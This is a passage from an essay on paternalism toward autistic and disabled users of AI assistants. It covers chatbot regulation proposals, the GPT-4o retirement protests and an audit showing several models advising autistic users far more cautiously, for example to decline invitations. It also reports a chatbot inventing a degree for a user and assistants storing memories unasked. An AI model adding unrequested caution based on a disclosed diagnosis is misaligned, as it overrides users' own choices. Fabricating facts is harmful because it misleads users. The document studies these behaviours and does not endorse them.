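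AI companies could repeat this mistake. A company that wants to find out how its detector treats autistic people might keep them out of its tests because the conversations could upset them. It would then release the detector without knowing how often the detector misreads them. Or the company might give a restricted assistant to everyone with a certain diagnosis. It would never learn how many of them would have been fine with the ordinary one, and it might take the absence of problems as proof that the restriction worked.

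### Applying the critique to AI

Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, think something like this is already happening to people who have long or emotionally rich conversations with assistants, many of them neurodivergent. Companies, regulators and clinicians tend to assume that these users are mistakenly attributing human qualities to a machine. Users then stop talking about the conversations they value, and companies design products that make such conversations harder to have. Because researchers see less of this use, it looks marginal, which seems to confirm that it was never worth supporting.

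Bye and Kuhlmann distinguish having power over people from having the authority to interpret their experience. To earn that authority, an institution should presume that people can report their own experience, show good grounds before overriding what they say, and remain open to correction. They think OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 shows what happens when these conditions aren't met. An estimated 800,000 users lost the model, and critics treated their protests as evidence of dangerous dependency instead of asking what the users had lost.

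Bye and Kuhlmann's theory could be hard to disprove. If researchers found few people who benefit from long conversations with AI, Bye and Kuhlmann could reply that the rest had been silenced. They do propose a fair test, which is to follow people over time as they use assistants that either preserve or cut off long conversations. They also overstate how far the law goes when they write that California's SB 243 treats emotional engagement with AI as presumptively pathological. The law leaves adults free to talk to a companion chatbot for as long as they like.

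Bye and Kuhlmann also point out that neurodivergent users often know what an AI is. This is a good answer to the claim that these users mistake AI for a person, but people can be harmed without making that mistake. Jacob Irwin's false belief was about faster-than-light travel, so knowing that ChatGPT was a machine would not have protected him.

Rizvi and colleagues held two interviews with each of 16 American researchers, designers and engineers who build humanlike AI. Nearly all had overlooked what their work might teach users and other developers about how people ought to communicate. The sample is small, but the team recruited partly through groups that support disabled people in computing, so the participants were probably not unusually indifferent to disability.

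Rizvi and colleagues also cite studies in which autistic people preferred less humanlike chatbots and robots. Bye and Kuhlmann emphasise neurodivergent users who value a relationship with an assistant. Both preferences could easily exist among autistic people, so a company that consulted only people with one of them would get a misleading answer.

Scholars who apply these ideas to AI often want companies to provide more protection. *AI Safety and Disability* (Dodd, 2026) reviews about 135 papers by accessibility researchers. One describes a career chatbot for neurodivergent jobseekers that invented a university degree for a user. Another examined the privacy policies of 18 assistive technologies and found that 13 included protections for children but none included any specifically for disabled people. Dodd complains that nobody requires companies to test AI systems with disabled users before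 release. He also describes a 2020 paper by Tanis and Lewis on dignity of risk, which found that many people with cognitive disabilities were avoiding AI altogether, even refusing to apply for jobs online, and so missed its benefits as well as some of its risks.

Bye and Kuhlmann accept that AI can feed delusions and exploit attachment, and they don't oppose crisis intervention or safeguards against harms for which there is clear evidence. They want companies to keep a public register of changes that affect how people can use an assistant, with the evidence for each change, and to submit to independent audits. Users would control what an assistant remembers and when a conversation ends, and the people most affected would help choose the default settings. Users could also challenge restrictions. If reminders to take a break kept interrupting the autistic woman who plans her days with an assistant,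 she could ask why, and the company would have to give its reasons instead of repeating its policy.

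## Two alternatives to labelling users: protect everyone, or let each adult choose

Disability-studies writers want disabled people to share in deciding who gets extra protection and what form it takes. Other critics would stop labelling users as vulnerable altogether. Some want rules that make assistants safer for everyone, while others would let each adult decide how to use an assistant.

### Rules for the product instead of the user

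Data & Society, an American research institute, has spent more than a year studying people who use assistants for emotional support. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, reports that users turned to general-purpose assistants when they were alone, and that most knew they weren't talking to a human. The reminders of this that many state laws require therefore give most users no new information.

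Oduro thinks the danger lies in how assistants behave. They can imitate intimacy, make distress worse and reinforce a user's detachment from reality, whatever the user's age. State laws typically restrict the design of assistants only for minors, and Oduro wants similar protection for adults. Among other things, states would:

- ban assistants from simulating human presence or encouraging users to isolate themselves
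- restrict designs that encourage dependence, such as prolonged "emotional looping"
- require "downshifts" that make a conversation less intense after a certain time
- make companies report how often their crisis detectors raise false alarms or miss real crises
- give users a way to complain about harmful replies, with human review of serious cases

The reports on detectors would be especially useful because OpenAI published no error rates with its estimates of how many users are in distress. But Oduro also wants assistants to recognise and respond to signs of despair and psychosis. An assistant that does this still sorts users, based on what they write instead of a diagnosis.

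EPIC's model law also covers everyone, children and adults alike. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, set out these main duties:

- Companies may not sell people's chats or use them to target advertising. They may train on an adult's chats only with consent, and may not train on a minor's at all.
- Companies may not profile a user's personality or behaviour beyond what the user's own request requires, although they may still process chats for safety.
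- The assistant must say that it isn't human before its first reply, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks.
- Companies may not imply that an assistant's answers are equivalent to those of a licensed doctor, lawyer or other professional.
- Companies must assess the risk of harm to users every month, using measures chosen by the state's attorney general or another official.
- Companies are liable for any injury that their assistant causes a user, even if they took all reasonable care.

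The bill's liability rule is much stricter than negligence law. Winters and colleagues compare a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to open, but those products are defective, and the rule doesn't require a defect.

Making companies pay for injuries could make them too cautious. Suppose a warmer tone comforts 10,000 lonely people and contributes to one serious injury. The company would have to pay for the injury but would earn nothing extra from the 10,000 if they would have subscribed anyway. It might therefore remove the warmer tone even if the tone did far more good than harm. Supporters can reply that companies currently have the opposite incentive, because they profit from users' attachment while users and their families suffer any harm it causes.

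Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) base their proposal in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* on that imbalance. They want a general duty of care for companies that provide companion chatbots, and they would count ChatGPT as one. The companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in their users' best interests. They argue that the law already places obligations on powerful parties who benefit when weaker ones rely on them, and that a company selling artificial friendship is such a party.

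They share Fineman's view that everyone is vulnerable, but they use it to decide who has a duty to protect users, rather than which users to protect. They assign that duty to whoever profits from users' reliance.

Fraser and colleagues want to keep the duty open-ended because companies can satisfy a list of specific rules without taking much care. They warn that Britain planned a broad duty of care for online platforms but ended up with fairly specific rules that protect companies who follow them. A company could reasonably object that it needs to know in advance what the law requires. Fraser and colleagues propose that regulators and industry develop guidance together, and they leave a full theory of the duty for later work.

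The phrase "best interests" is a bigger problem for anyone worried about paternalism, because guardians have long used it to justify making decisions for disabled people. A company with a legal duty to act in a user's best interests may feel safer following its own opinion of what those are when the user disagrees.

### What a uniform rule could take away

A rule that treats everyone alike can still burden some people more than others. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes disabled people as early and intensive users of assistants. It cites studies of neurodivergent "power users" with elaborate prompting routines, and of autistic workers who called an assistant "the only thing I can trust" for help with communication. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) found that autistic people used ChatGPT to interpret hidden meanings and office etiquette, and to get started on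 tasks when they felt stuck. One person learned from ChatGPT that they might be autistic, and a professional confirmed it a year later.

Most of the People-First Chatbot Bill would take nothing from these users. The autistic woman who plans her days with an assistant may gain more than most people when its maker stops selling her chats, because she tells it so much. She could still ask it to remember how she likes instructions worded, since the bill allows profiling needed to fulfil a user's request.

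Rules about the conversation itself are riskier for her. The bill would interrupt her two-hour planning session halfway through with a notice that the assistant isn't human. Under Oduro's proposal, the assistant might also change its manner after a set time, which would be hard on someone who relies on it to behave the same way every evening. The bill requires notices to be accessible to disabled users, but a notice that works with a screen reader can still break the concentration of someone with ADHD.

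A legislature could let users switch the notices off. That would solve her problem, but it would make the rule only a default that each adult could keep or reject.

Fraser and colleagues take this objection seriously. When a company makes a chatbot less warm, users report a sense of loss, which Fraser and colleagues call a "secondary harm". They want companies to introduce restrictions gradually and with notice. Yet they also call it promising that OpenAI moves severely distressed users to less emotive models. Many of the users who protested against OpenAI considered that switching itself a harm.

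### Treating adults like adults

FIRE, an American free speech group, opposes making companies liable for the psychological effects of their assistants on adults. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* argues that if the lawsuits against OpenAI succeed, companies will have to remove anything that might affect their most vulnerable users. They would then treat every adult as someone "on suicide watch".

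FIRE's legal argument is that an assistant is a tool for expression, like the printing press, and that a person decides what to ask it and what to do with the answer. American courts have long refused to hold musicians and broadcasters liable for their work's psychological effects on people who choose to engage with it. FIRE also argues that adulthood includes "the freedom to err", which is close to dignity of risk.

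The comparison with music and broadcasting is weaker than FIRE suggests, because GPT-4o tailored its replies to what Michael Lines told it, while a rapper's song is the same for every listener. The law is also less settled for chatbots, as the Florida ruling on Character.AI showed.

FIRE also directs its argument at courts and legislatures. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so an adult can't use it to make a private company such as OpenAI remove safeguards from its own product.

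OpenAI has adopted the principle, with limits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that staff use the phrase "Treat our adult users like adults", which he explained as giving people as much freedom as possible without causing harm or reducing anyone else's freedom. For example, ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but by default it shouldn't explain how to commit one.

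A month later, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for adults. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". According to *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), he said the company would still respond appropriately to people in a mental health crisis and would help users reach their long-term goals "without being paternalistic".

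OpenAI shelved the erotic feature indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). It wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). The decision may have been wise, but it shows how easily a company can withdraw a freedom it has granted.

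### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In late September, eleven days after Altman published his principle about adults, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT was switching models during emotional conversations.

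On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. In the announcement, it repeated its commitment to "treating adults like adults" (OpenAI, 2026). More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026). *'I'm grieving'* (TechRadar, 2026) reported that some accused OpenAI of hypocrisy for claiming to care about users' wellbeing while causing them so much distress.

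*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as work. Some users complained about paternalism directly. One compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants.

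Lai also found talk of users' rights in about 52% of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with 15% of posts that described losing a choice more mildly or not at all. But only 31 posts used the stronger words, and people who complain of being forced tend to talk about rights anyway, so this is weak evidence that the loss of choice turned private grief into political protest.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that were clear enough to classify, 27,560 made at least one demand:

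| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and take responsibility for them | 46% |
| OpenAI should keep or restore GPT-4o | 42% |
| OpenAI should stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour, including switching and safety measures | 21% |
| Users should have more control over which model they use | 20% |
| People should stop portraying these users as addicted, deluded or fake | 13% |

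More posts demanded an explanation than demanded the model. GPT-4o mini, an AI model, classified the posts, and Wu's checks on its accuracy are still at an early stage. The average account posted about ten times, so the most active users had more influence on the totals. Wu avoided inferring who the users were, so the percentages don't measure how many of them were disabled.

Neither study shows that the retirement was paternalistic. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use. If that was the reason, the retirement was a business decision and doesn't meet Dworkin's third condition, however painful it was for users. The automatic switching is a better example of paternalism for the protesters to cite.

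### What disabled users said they lost

Duchesne and Xu (2025), in *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, asked about disability directly. Of their 645 respondents, 549 had used GPT-4o, and about two-thirds of those reported a disability or health condition. The 78 autistic respondents included many who said GPT-4o let them communicate without "translating" themselves (87%) and understood their literal, detailed style (72%). If they lost it, many expected:

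- more sensory or cognitive overload (82%)
- more difficulty preparing for social situations (76%)
- a return to masking, which means hiding autistic traits to fit in (71%)
- the loss of essential daily routines (62%)

Duchesne and Xu also found that, among current GPT-4o users, 55% of those with a disability or condition said they had gone without necessary support at a critical moment because of concerns about the switching, compared with 35% of those without one. In a follow-up survey of 110 disabled users who relied on GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, 79% said the newer safeguards made this use harder or impossible. Only 3% said the safeguards had led them to contact other people.

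These figures probably exaggerate the harm. Duchesne and Xu openly state that they belong to the campaign, and they recruited respondents through its hashtag and a forum for complaints about ChatGPT. People content with the new models had little reason to answer. The comparison between disabled and other users is more useful because both groups were recruited from the same places. If disabled users discuss their health and feelings more often, ChatGPT may switch them to another model more often, so a safeguard that never mentions disability could still affect them most.

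Some of the campaign's claims are much less credible. Duchesne and Xu found that people who relied more on GPT-4o remembered greater improvements in their lives, and compared the size of this effect with that of antidepressants. But researchers measure the effect of antidepressants against a placebo, and this survey had no such comparison. A press release from the #keep4o community repeated the antidepressant comparison and quoted someone who said their irritable bowel syndrome had disappeared after two weeks with GPT-4o.

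There are more modest reasons to think some of the losses were real. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune (2026) that neurodivergent users could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, or from using one like a journal. *Stereotype and Severance* (Conta, 2026) argues that losing a familiar model is hardest on people who depend on consistency. This is plausible, but a working paper's argument can't show how often it happens.

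Users may have been wrong about what changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy by scoring 2,100 replies from GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 difficult scenarios, and found no significant difference in empathy. But most users had moved to the full GPT-5 and its successors, which the paper did not test. An empathy score also can't measure the loss of a familiar routine, which worried many autistic respondents.

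### Whether the choice is free

People may want to keep a product because the company designed it to make them want to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On this view, their protests are evidence of a safety problem. Fraser and colleagues add that companies have commercial reasons to make chatbots always available and constantly affirming, which encourages users to depend on them.

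Some users do describe losing control. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) analysed 2,428 Reddit posts from two communities, one of them r/ChatbotAddiction. Its sample has the opposite bias to the #keep4o surveys, since people who are happy with their chatbot don't usually join a forum about addiction. The two kinds of study show that both experiences exist, but neither can show which is more common.

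A protest is also poor evidence that someone's choice isn't free. People would protest if a company disabled their hearing aids, but that wouldn't mean they were addicted to them. If every objection counts as a symptom, an attached user can never show that the attachment is good for them. It would be fairer to ask whether the user has tried to stop and failed, is neglecting things they care about, and still endorses the habit when they think about it calmly.

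Someone who wants to give up a chatbot but keeps returning to it could set themselves a time limit, which fits easily with letting adults choose. Jacob Irwin's case is much harder, because he believed in his discovery and would probably have refused a limit. In Duchesne and Xu's follow-up survey, 94% of respondents said they would sign a waiver taking responsibility for their own use if it meant no more switching. Irwin might well have signed one. A waiver signed months before a crisis is better evidence of consent than one signed during it, but few people can predict what they would want if they became psychotic.

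Letting adults choose therefore works well for people who can judge their own situation, but it fails some of those in the greatest danger. A soft paternalist could accept most of this approach and still want an assistant to question a user who shows signs of delusion.

### Who sets the rule

Supporters of uniform protection mostly trust regulators to decide what an assistant may do, while supporters of individual choice trust adults to decide for themselves. In practice, adults can choose only from what a company offers. For example, OpenAI alone decided to restore GPT-4o after the protests of August 2025 and not to restore it after those of February 2026.

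Disability-studies writers would ask who makes the rules, and both proposals fall short on that question. Under the People-First Chatbot Bill, the attorney general or another official decides which harms companies must measure, and the bill doesn't require that official to consult disabled people. None of the organisations that endorsed it is recognisably disability-led. Fraser and colleagues would leave the detailed guidance to regulators and industry. Data & Society comes closest to sharing the work by including users in a group that will explore design limits, but Oduro doesn't say whether any of those users will be disabled or whether they will have a vote.

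FIRE would give a disabled adult the same freedom as anyone else, which is better than restricting her because of a diagnosis. On her own, she can ignore a notice or cancel her subscription, but she has no say in how often the notice appears, what triggers a switch of model, or how long an old model remains available. To influence those decisions, she would need to act with other people, and a company or regulator would have to be obliged to listen to them.

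## What happens when an assistant knows that a user is autistic

Many autistic people tell assistants about their diagnosis because ordinary replies don't suit them. *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping and colleagues, 2024) studied 61 online communities for neurodivergent people, where users complained that assistants' replies were too neurotypical. Some responded by describing their condition in the instructions they gave the assistant.

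People who want more protection for vulnerable users and people who distrust such protection expect different results when a user discloses that they are autistic. Michael Lines's lawyers argue that an assistant should take a user's known diagnosis into account when interpreting warning signs. Milton's double empathy problem suggests that a model trained mainly on non-autistic writers' accounts of autism will misjudge autistic users, however much they disclose.

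The largest test so far is a Virginia Tech study, *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), which measured how six models changed their advice on everyday decisions when a user said they were autistic. Caleb Wohn, who led the team and is autistic, says in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* (Petrova, 2026) that when he was growing up he would have been tempted to ask for advice from something that "seems objective".

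### How the audit worked

Wohn and colleagues took 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier research and wrote a dilemma for each, in the form "Should I do A or B?" For the stereotype that autistic people are introverted, a tired worker asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. For the stereotype that they are obsessive, someone asks whether to suggest a favourite film or try a new one. The six models were instructed to keep both options reasonable, and each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, for a total of 120 questions per stereotype.

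Each model answered each question ten times under four conditions:

- The user gave no information about themselves.
- The user said they were autistic, in one of five phrasings.
- The user claimed the stereotypical trait, such as being introverted or shy.
- The user claimed the opposite trait, such as being outgoing.

The models had to pick A or B and give a reason. In all, they produced about 345,000 answers.

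Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Chance alone would produce about four. More than half of the changes concerned just four stereotypes, and in those the models mostly became more cautious. The largest shift for each, in percentage points, was as follows:

| Cautious advice | Model | No disclosure | User says they are autistic |
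|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a social invitation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.5% | 74% |
| Stick with a favourite | Llama 4 Scout | 24% | 79% |
| Stay at home instead of going on a date | Llama 4 Scout | 49% | 69% |
| Let it go instead of confronting someone | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35% | 48% |

For the invitations, Wohn and colleagues report a "gap" of .79 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The plain difference between the two rates is 59 percentage points. To get their gap, they divide the difference by the larger rate. Claude advised declining 892 times out of 1,200 with disclosure and 186 times without it, so the gap is

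(892 − 186) / 892 = 0.79

In other words, Claude gave this advice 79% less often when the user did not mention autism. This measure is problematic because it depends on which option one counts. On the questions about favourites, Claude's gap is .34 for advice to stick with the favourite but .81 for advice to try something new, even though the rates with and without a mention of autism differ by 31 percentage points either way.

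In some cases, GPT-4o mini's advice became less cautious when users said they were autistic. The advice was more often to push for an unusual idea in a group project (82%, up from 70%) and to ask a colleague to stop an annoying habit. Disclosure had little effect on answers to questions about honesty, meanness or low intelligence.

### Whether stereotypes explain the change

The conditions in which users claimed a trait tested whether the questions could detect stereotypes. For example, if models gave introverted and outgoing users the same advice about invitations, those questions could not be used to measure the stereotype of introversion. The trait changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations.

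The check also allows a comparison between the two words: if "autistic" worked as another word for "introverted", both should have about the same effect.

| Model | Advice to decline: no disclosure | "Introverted" or a similar word | "Autistic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% | 56% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 41% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 54% | 77% |
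| Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 50% | 84% |
| Qwen3 235B | 44% | 55% | 75% |

Five of the six models gave users who said they were autistic more advice to stay at home than they gave users who said they were introverted or shy. Being autistic doesn't imply disliking company, so this doesn't seem like sensible tailoring.

When users asked about confronting someone, saying they were autistic sometimes had the opposite effect from saying they were dangerous. DeepSeek-V3 recommended the confrontation 69% of the time when users called themselves dangerous or something similar, and 62% of the time when they called themselves calm. When users said they were autistic, the figure fell from 67% to 57%. Wohn and colleagues group this result under the stereotype that autistic people are dangerous, but DeepSeek was probably not treating them that way and may have been treating them as fragile.

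Wohn and colleagues also tested the connection question by question. If disclosure works through a stereotype, autism should change the advice most on the same questions where the trait does. They measured this with a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relationship. Some correlations were fairly strong, such as .55 for Claude on invitations and .77 for GPT-4o mini on creativity. But the models' averages ranged from .01 for Qwen to .33 for DeepSeek, and a correlation of .33 means that one effect accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other.

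The true correlations may be somewhat higher. Each model answered each question only ten times per condition, and the resulting noise in the rates for single questions weakens correlations. Even so, something besides the 12 stereotypes probably affected the answers. Wohn and colleagues suggest that the models treated autism as a disorder to manage, or gave answers based on assumptions about what an autistic person would want to hear. A model might also become more careful when a user mentions any diagnosis. The audit didn't test this, because it included no users who disclosed something else, such as asthma or depression.

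It also can't show which advice was better. Without disclosure, Claude advised tired workers to go out for drinks about 85% of the time, which might be bad advice for many people who aren't autistic. Real users also rarely force an assistant to choose between two options without letting it ask a question or suggest going for half an hour.

### What autistic adults thought of the advice

Wohn and colleagues showed some of these results to 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. Each participant saw three charts of how disclosure changed the models' choices and three pairs of ordinary written replies, with each pair containing one reply with disclosure and one without.

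Participants disagreed about whether the caution was good. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, and said that "this sort of advice could have really negative effects on the person". Another thought the same answer made some sense. A third appreciated cautious advice because they didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". A fourth said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some participants found caution helpful in one situation and patronising in another, so sorting autistic users into those who want it and those who don't would not solve the problem.

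Participants were more positive about the style of the written replies. Several thought that disclosing autism led to more specific advice with concrete steps, and one called the replies given without disclosure "word vomit". But the specific replies could also be cold. The paper's title mentions Spock because one participant thought a reply seemed to be written for someone without emotions. That participant also noticed that models praised neurotypical users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in.

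A participant who saw a chart assumed that the model had been condescending, but softened after reading the model's stated reason, which was about the autistic person's comfort. That reaction should worry anyone who hopes that explanations will keep assistants honest, because a considerate reason doesn't show that the advice suited the user. The model could have given an equally pleasant reason for going to the party, and a user who sees only one answer can't know that a neurotypical colleague would have got the other.

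Most participants, including some of the harshest critics, said they would still disclose their autism when asking for advice about other people. One planned to tell ChatGPT as soon as the interview ended. Only one said they wouldn't, because it might change how the assistant phrased its answers.

By Dworkin's definition, most of this advice isn't paternalism, because it doesn't stop anyone from going to a party and nothing in the audit suggests a company decided that autistic people should stay home. The pattern probably emerged from training. Nobody seems to have had to defend the idea that autistic users need more caution, because it was apparently never written down as a rule.

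The advice could still do harm over time. Someone who regularly asks an assistant about invitations, and is told three times out of four to decline, may end up with fewer friends. Loneliness is already a reason for concern about suicide among autistic people, so caution meant to protect them could increase that risk. But the advice might help those who exhaust themselves by accepting too many invitations. There is little evidence for either possibility, because Wohn and colleagues did not follow anyone who took the advice.

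### What people use assistants for

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* covers a much wider range of conversations than the audit, drawing on 3,984 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr between January 2023 and September 2025. Telling ChatGPT that they were autistic seems to have helped some users. One person typed "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and reported that it helped. Others used ChatGPT to calm down without burdening their families, or found it a relief to write bluntly to something that wouldn't take offence.

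ChatGPT interpreted other people's messages for users and rewrote users' own blunt drafts as polite office prose. Masking is tiring even when a person does it unaided, and some users got stuck relying on ChatGPT for it. One came to use it for every email and called the result "the ultimate masking", because other people were no longer really dealing with them.

The paper also lists "reinforcing delusional thinking" as a risk, but in most of the posts it quotes, users warn that ChatGPT tends to agree with people who suspect they are autistic, which makes it a poor source of a diagnosis. That is a real problem, but much less serious than Jacob Irwin's belief that he could travel faster than light. Other users objected to ChatGPT on moral grounds, such as its effect on the environment or on artists' jobs, and some stopped using it even though they had found it useful.

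The posts can't show how common any of this is. People who write about ChatGPT online are unlikely to be typical of autistic people, and one researcher did most of the coding. The team recorded 239 kinds of benefit and 50 kinds of risk, but that doesn't mean benefits were about five times as frequent.

Interviews have produced similar findings. Giri, Brady and Marathe (2026) interviewed 23 neurodivergent adults, most of them autistic or with ADHD, for *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots*. Participants used chatbots to summarise long texts and upsetting messages, and to break large tasks into steps. Twelve described using AI to mask, and eight used it in place of human contact, sometimes to avoid burdening friends. Some knew about the privacy risks but ignored them when distressed.

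The eight participants who used AI in place of people make the audit's results look more serious. If someone already turns to a chatbot to avoid burdening their friends, an assistant that also advises them to skip social events could isolate them further. But the sample was mostly young, American and comfortable with technology, and it left out people who don't use AI. The study also can't show whether participants would otherwise have talked to a friend or to nobody.

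### Newer models and the problem of masking

The companies that made the audited models have since released newer ones, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the audit on them. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) comes closest. It tested GPT-5's chat version and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are also no longer the newest models.

Gupta and Buryi wrote four profiles of imaginary users: one autistic, one with ADHD, one dyslexic, and one who was autistic and had ADHD. They put these in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. They then asked 24 open-ended questions, some of which invited the model to encourage masking, such as how to "act more normal" in meetings. They asked each question with no profile, with a profile alone, or with a profile and explicit instructions, including one not to advise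 masking.

Two AI models scored the 576 replies from 0 to 4 for how strongly they encouraged masking:

| Model | No profile | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

With a profile alone, the models used more headings, gave more detail in each step, and used words like "maybe" and "perhaps" far less often. But the profile made almost no difference to how much they encouraged masking. Only the explicit instructions reduced that, by 44% for Claude and 36% for GPT-5, which mainly shows that the models can follow an instruction.

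This doesn't show whether newer models still advise autistic users to stay at home, because Gupta and Buryi didn't compare advice for and against particular activities. Their models scored close to zero for treating users like children and for stereotyping them, but the two AI judges agreed so poorly on these qualities that the scores mean very little. No neurodivergent people rated the replies or helped to write the instructions.

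The instruction against masking can also conflict with what the user wants. Without the instruction, both models answered the user's question about how to act more normal in meetings with practical tips for acting like everyone else. With it, they told the user not to aim for normal, and offered to help work out what the boss meant by "read the room". Gupta and Buryi had good reason to prefer the second answer, since research connects masking with poor mental health. But the user may have needed to act more normal to keep their job. About half of Giri and colleagues' participants used AI for masking, and a company that forbade this would be overriding their wishes for their own good.

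That would be closer to paternalism than the cautious advice in the audit, because somebody would have chosen it deliberately. It would be different if a user wrote the instruction for themselves. A soft paternalist could also accept an assistant that mentioned the downsides of masking once and then gave the tips anyway.

### When the assistant remembers

In the audit, each disclosure affected a single answer. An assistant with memory can carry a disclosure into later conversations, when the user may not be thinking about it. Suppose the autistic woman who plans her days with an assistant tells it about her diagnosis because she wants literal wording. Two months later, she asks whether to go to a colleague's leaving party. If the assistant behaves like the models in the audit, it may advise her to stay at home because of a diagnosis she disclosed for a different reason.

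*When Disability Disclosure Travels* reports similar problems from interviews with 12 disabled Americans. One participant told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even on days when no caregiver was there. Assistants also failed to use what users had told them. One suggested a walk to someone after discussing that person's muscular dystrophy at length.

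Only one of the 12 participants selected autism or another form of neurodivergence, so the interviews are indirect evidence about autistic users. They suggest that assistants can make too much of a disability in one answer and too little in the next. Several participants still welcomed memory because it saved them from explaining themselves repeatedly.

Some users may not have chosen to disclose anything. One blind participant believed that ChatGPT had worked out their blindness from documents they uploaded. The paper also cites an analysis of 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without the user asking, and about a third of the users had health information in memory. If an autistic person avoids mentioning their diagnosis, the assistant might still act on it.

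### The controls users asked for

The people Wohn and colleagues interviewed wanted more say in how an assistant uses what it knows about them. They suggested:

- a form or menu where users enter their own traits and what they are working on, instead of leaving the assistant to learn about them automatically
- a way to ask for an answer meant for an autistic person or for a neurotypical one
- a way to state the aim of a question, such as understanding oneself better or getting on with neurotypical people
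- comparing answers to the same question with and without disclosure
- temporary chats, in which a disclosure won't affect later conversations

Wohn and colleagues add a slider between comforting advice and advice that encourages people to try things. The participants in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* wanted to control where the assistant used a fact about them, how long it kept it and who could see it. One also wanted the assistant to explain why it was bringing up something from an earlier conversation. But four of the eight who discussed deciding this for every message didn't want to. A user can't always predict when a fact will become relevant, and managing an assistant is work that other people don't have to do.

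Entering traits by hand gives an assistant more information than the label "autistic" does, but the audit found that traits also change its advice more often. Some participants recommended describing specific traits instead of saying "I am autistic", and in the interviews about memory, half of the participants first described an instruction they had given, not a diagnosis. When users asked Gemini 2.0 Flash whether to comfort an upset friend or suggest a therapist, it suggested the therapist about 35% of the time, whether or not they said they were autistic. It did so 65% of the time if they said they had poor social skills, or something similar. A person who has heard all their life that they are bad with people might enter that in the form, and the assistant would then be more likely to advise them to leave the comforting to someone else.

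An instruction such as "use literal language" carries less of this risk, because it specifies how the assistant should write without describing what the user can't do. Comparing answers would help with the remaining risk. A user who sees that the assistant recommends the party to everyone except autistic people can decide whether the difference suits her. She can already make this comparison by asking the question in two temporary chats and mentioning her diagnosis in only one. Since models can answer the same question differently each time, she might need to repeat the comparison to be sure that the diagnosis made the difference.

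## Who decides when the user and a carer disagree

Some users can't fill in a form about their traits or compare two answers without help from a parent, spouse or paid carer, who may not want what the user wants. A daughter might want her father, who has dementia, to stop asking an AI assistant about his medication, while he thinks it is none of her business.

### Equal legal capacity

Under Article 12 of the UN disability convention, disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties and to exercise them, for example by signing a lease or refusing an operation. Mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions, which varies between people and with their circumstances. If a court or doctor finds that a disabled person lacks the mental capacity to make a decision, many countries let someone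 else make it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejected this practice in its *General comment No. 1* (2014).

The Committee describes three grounds on which authorities take decisions away from disabled people:

- the person has a certain diagnosis
- the person has made a choice that others think will turn out badly
- the person seems unable to understand or weigh the relevant information

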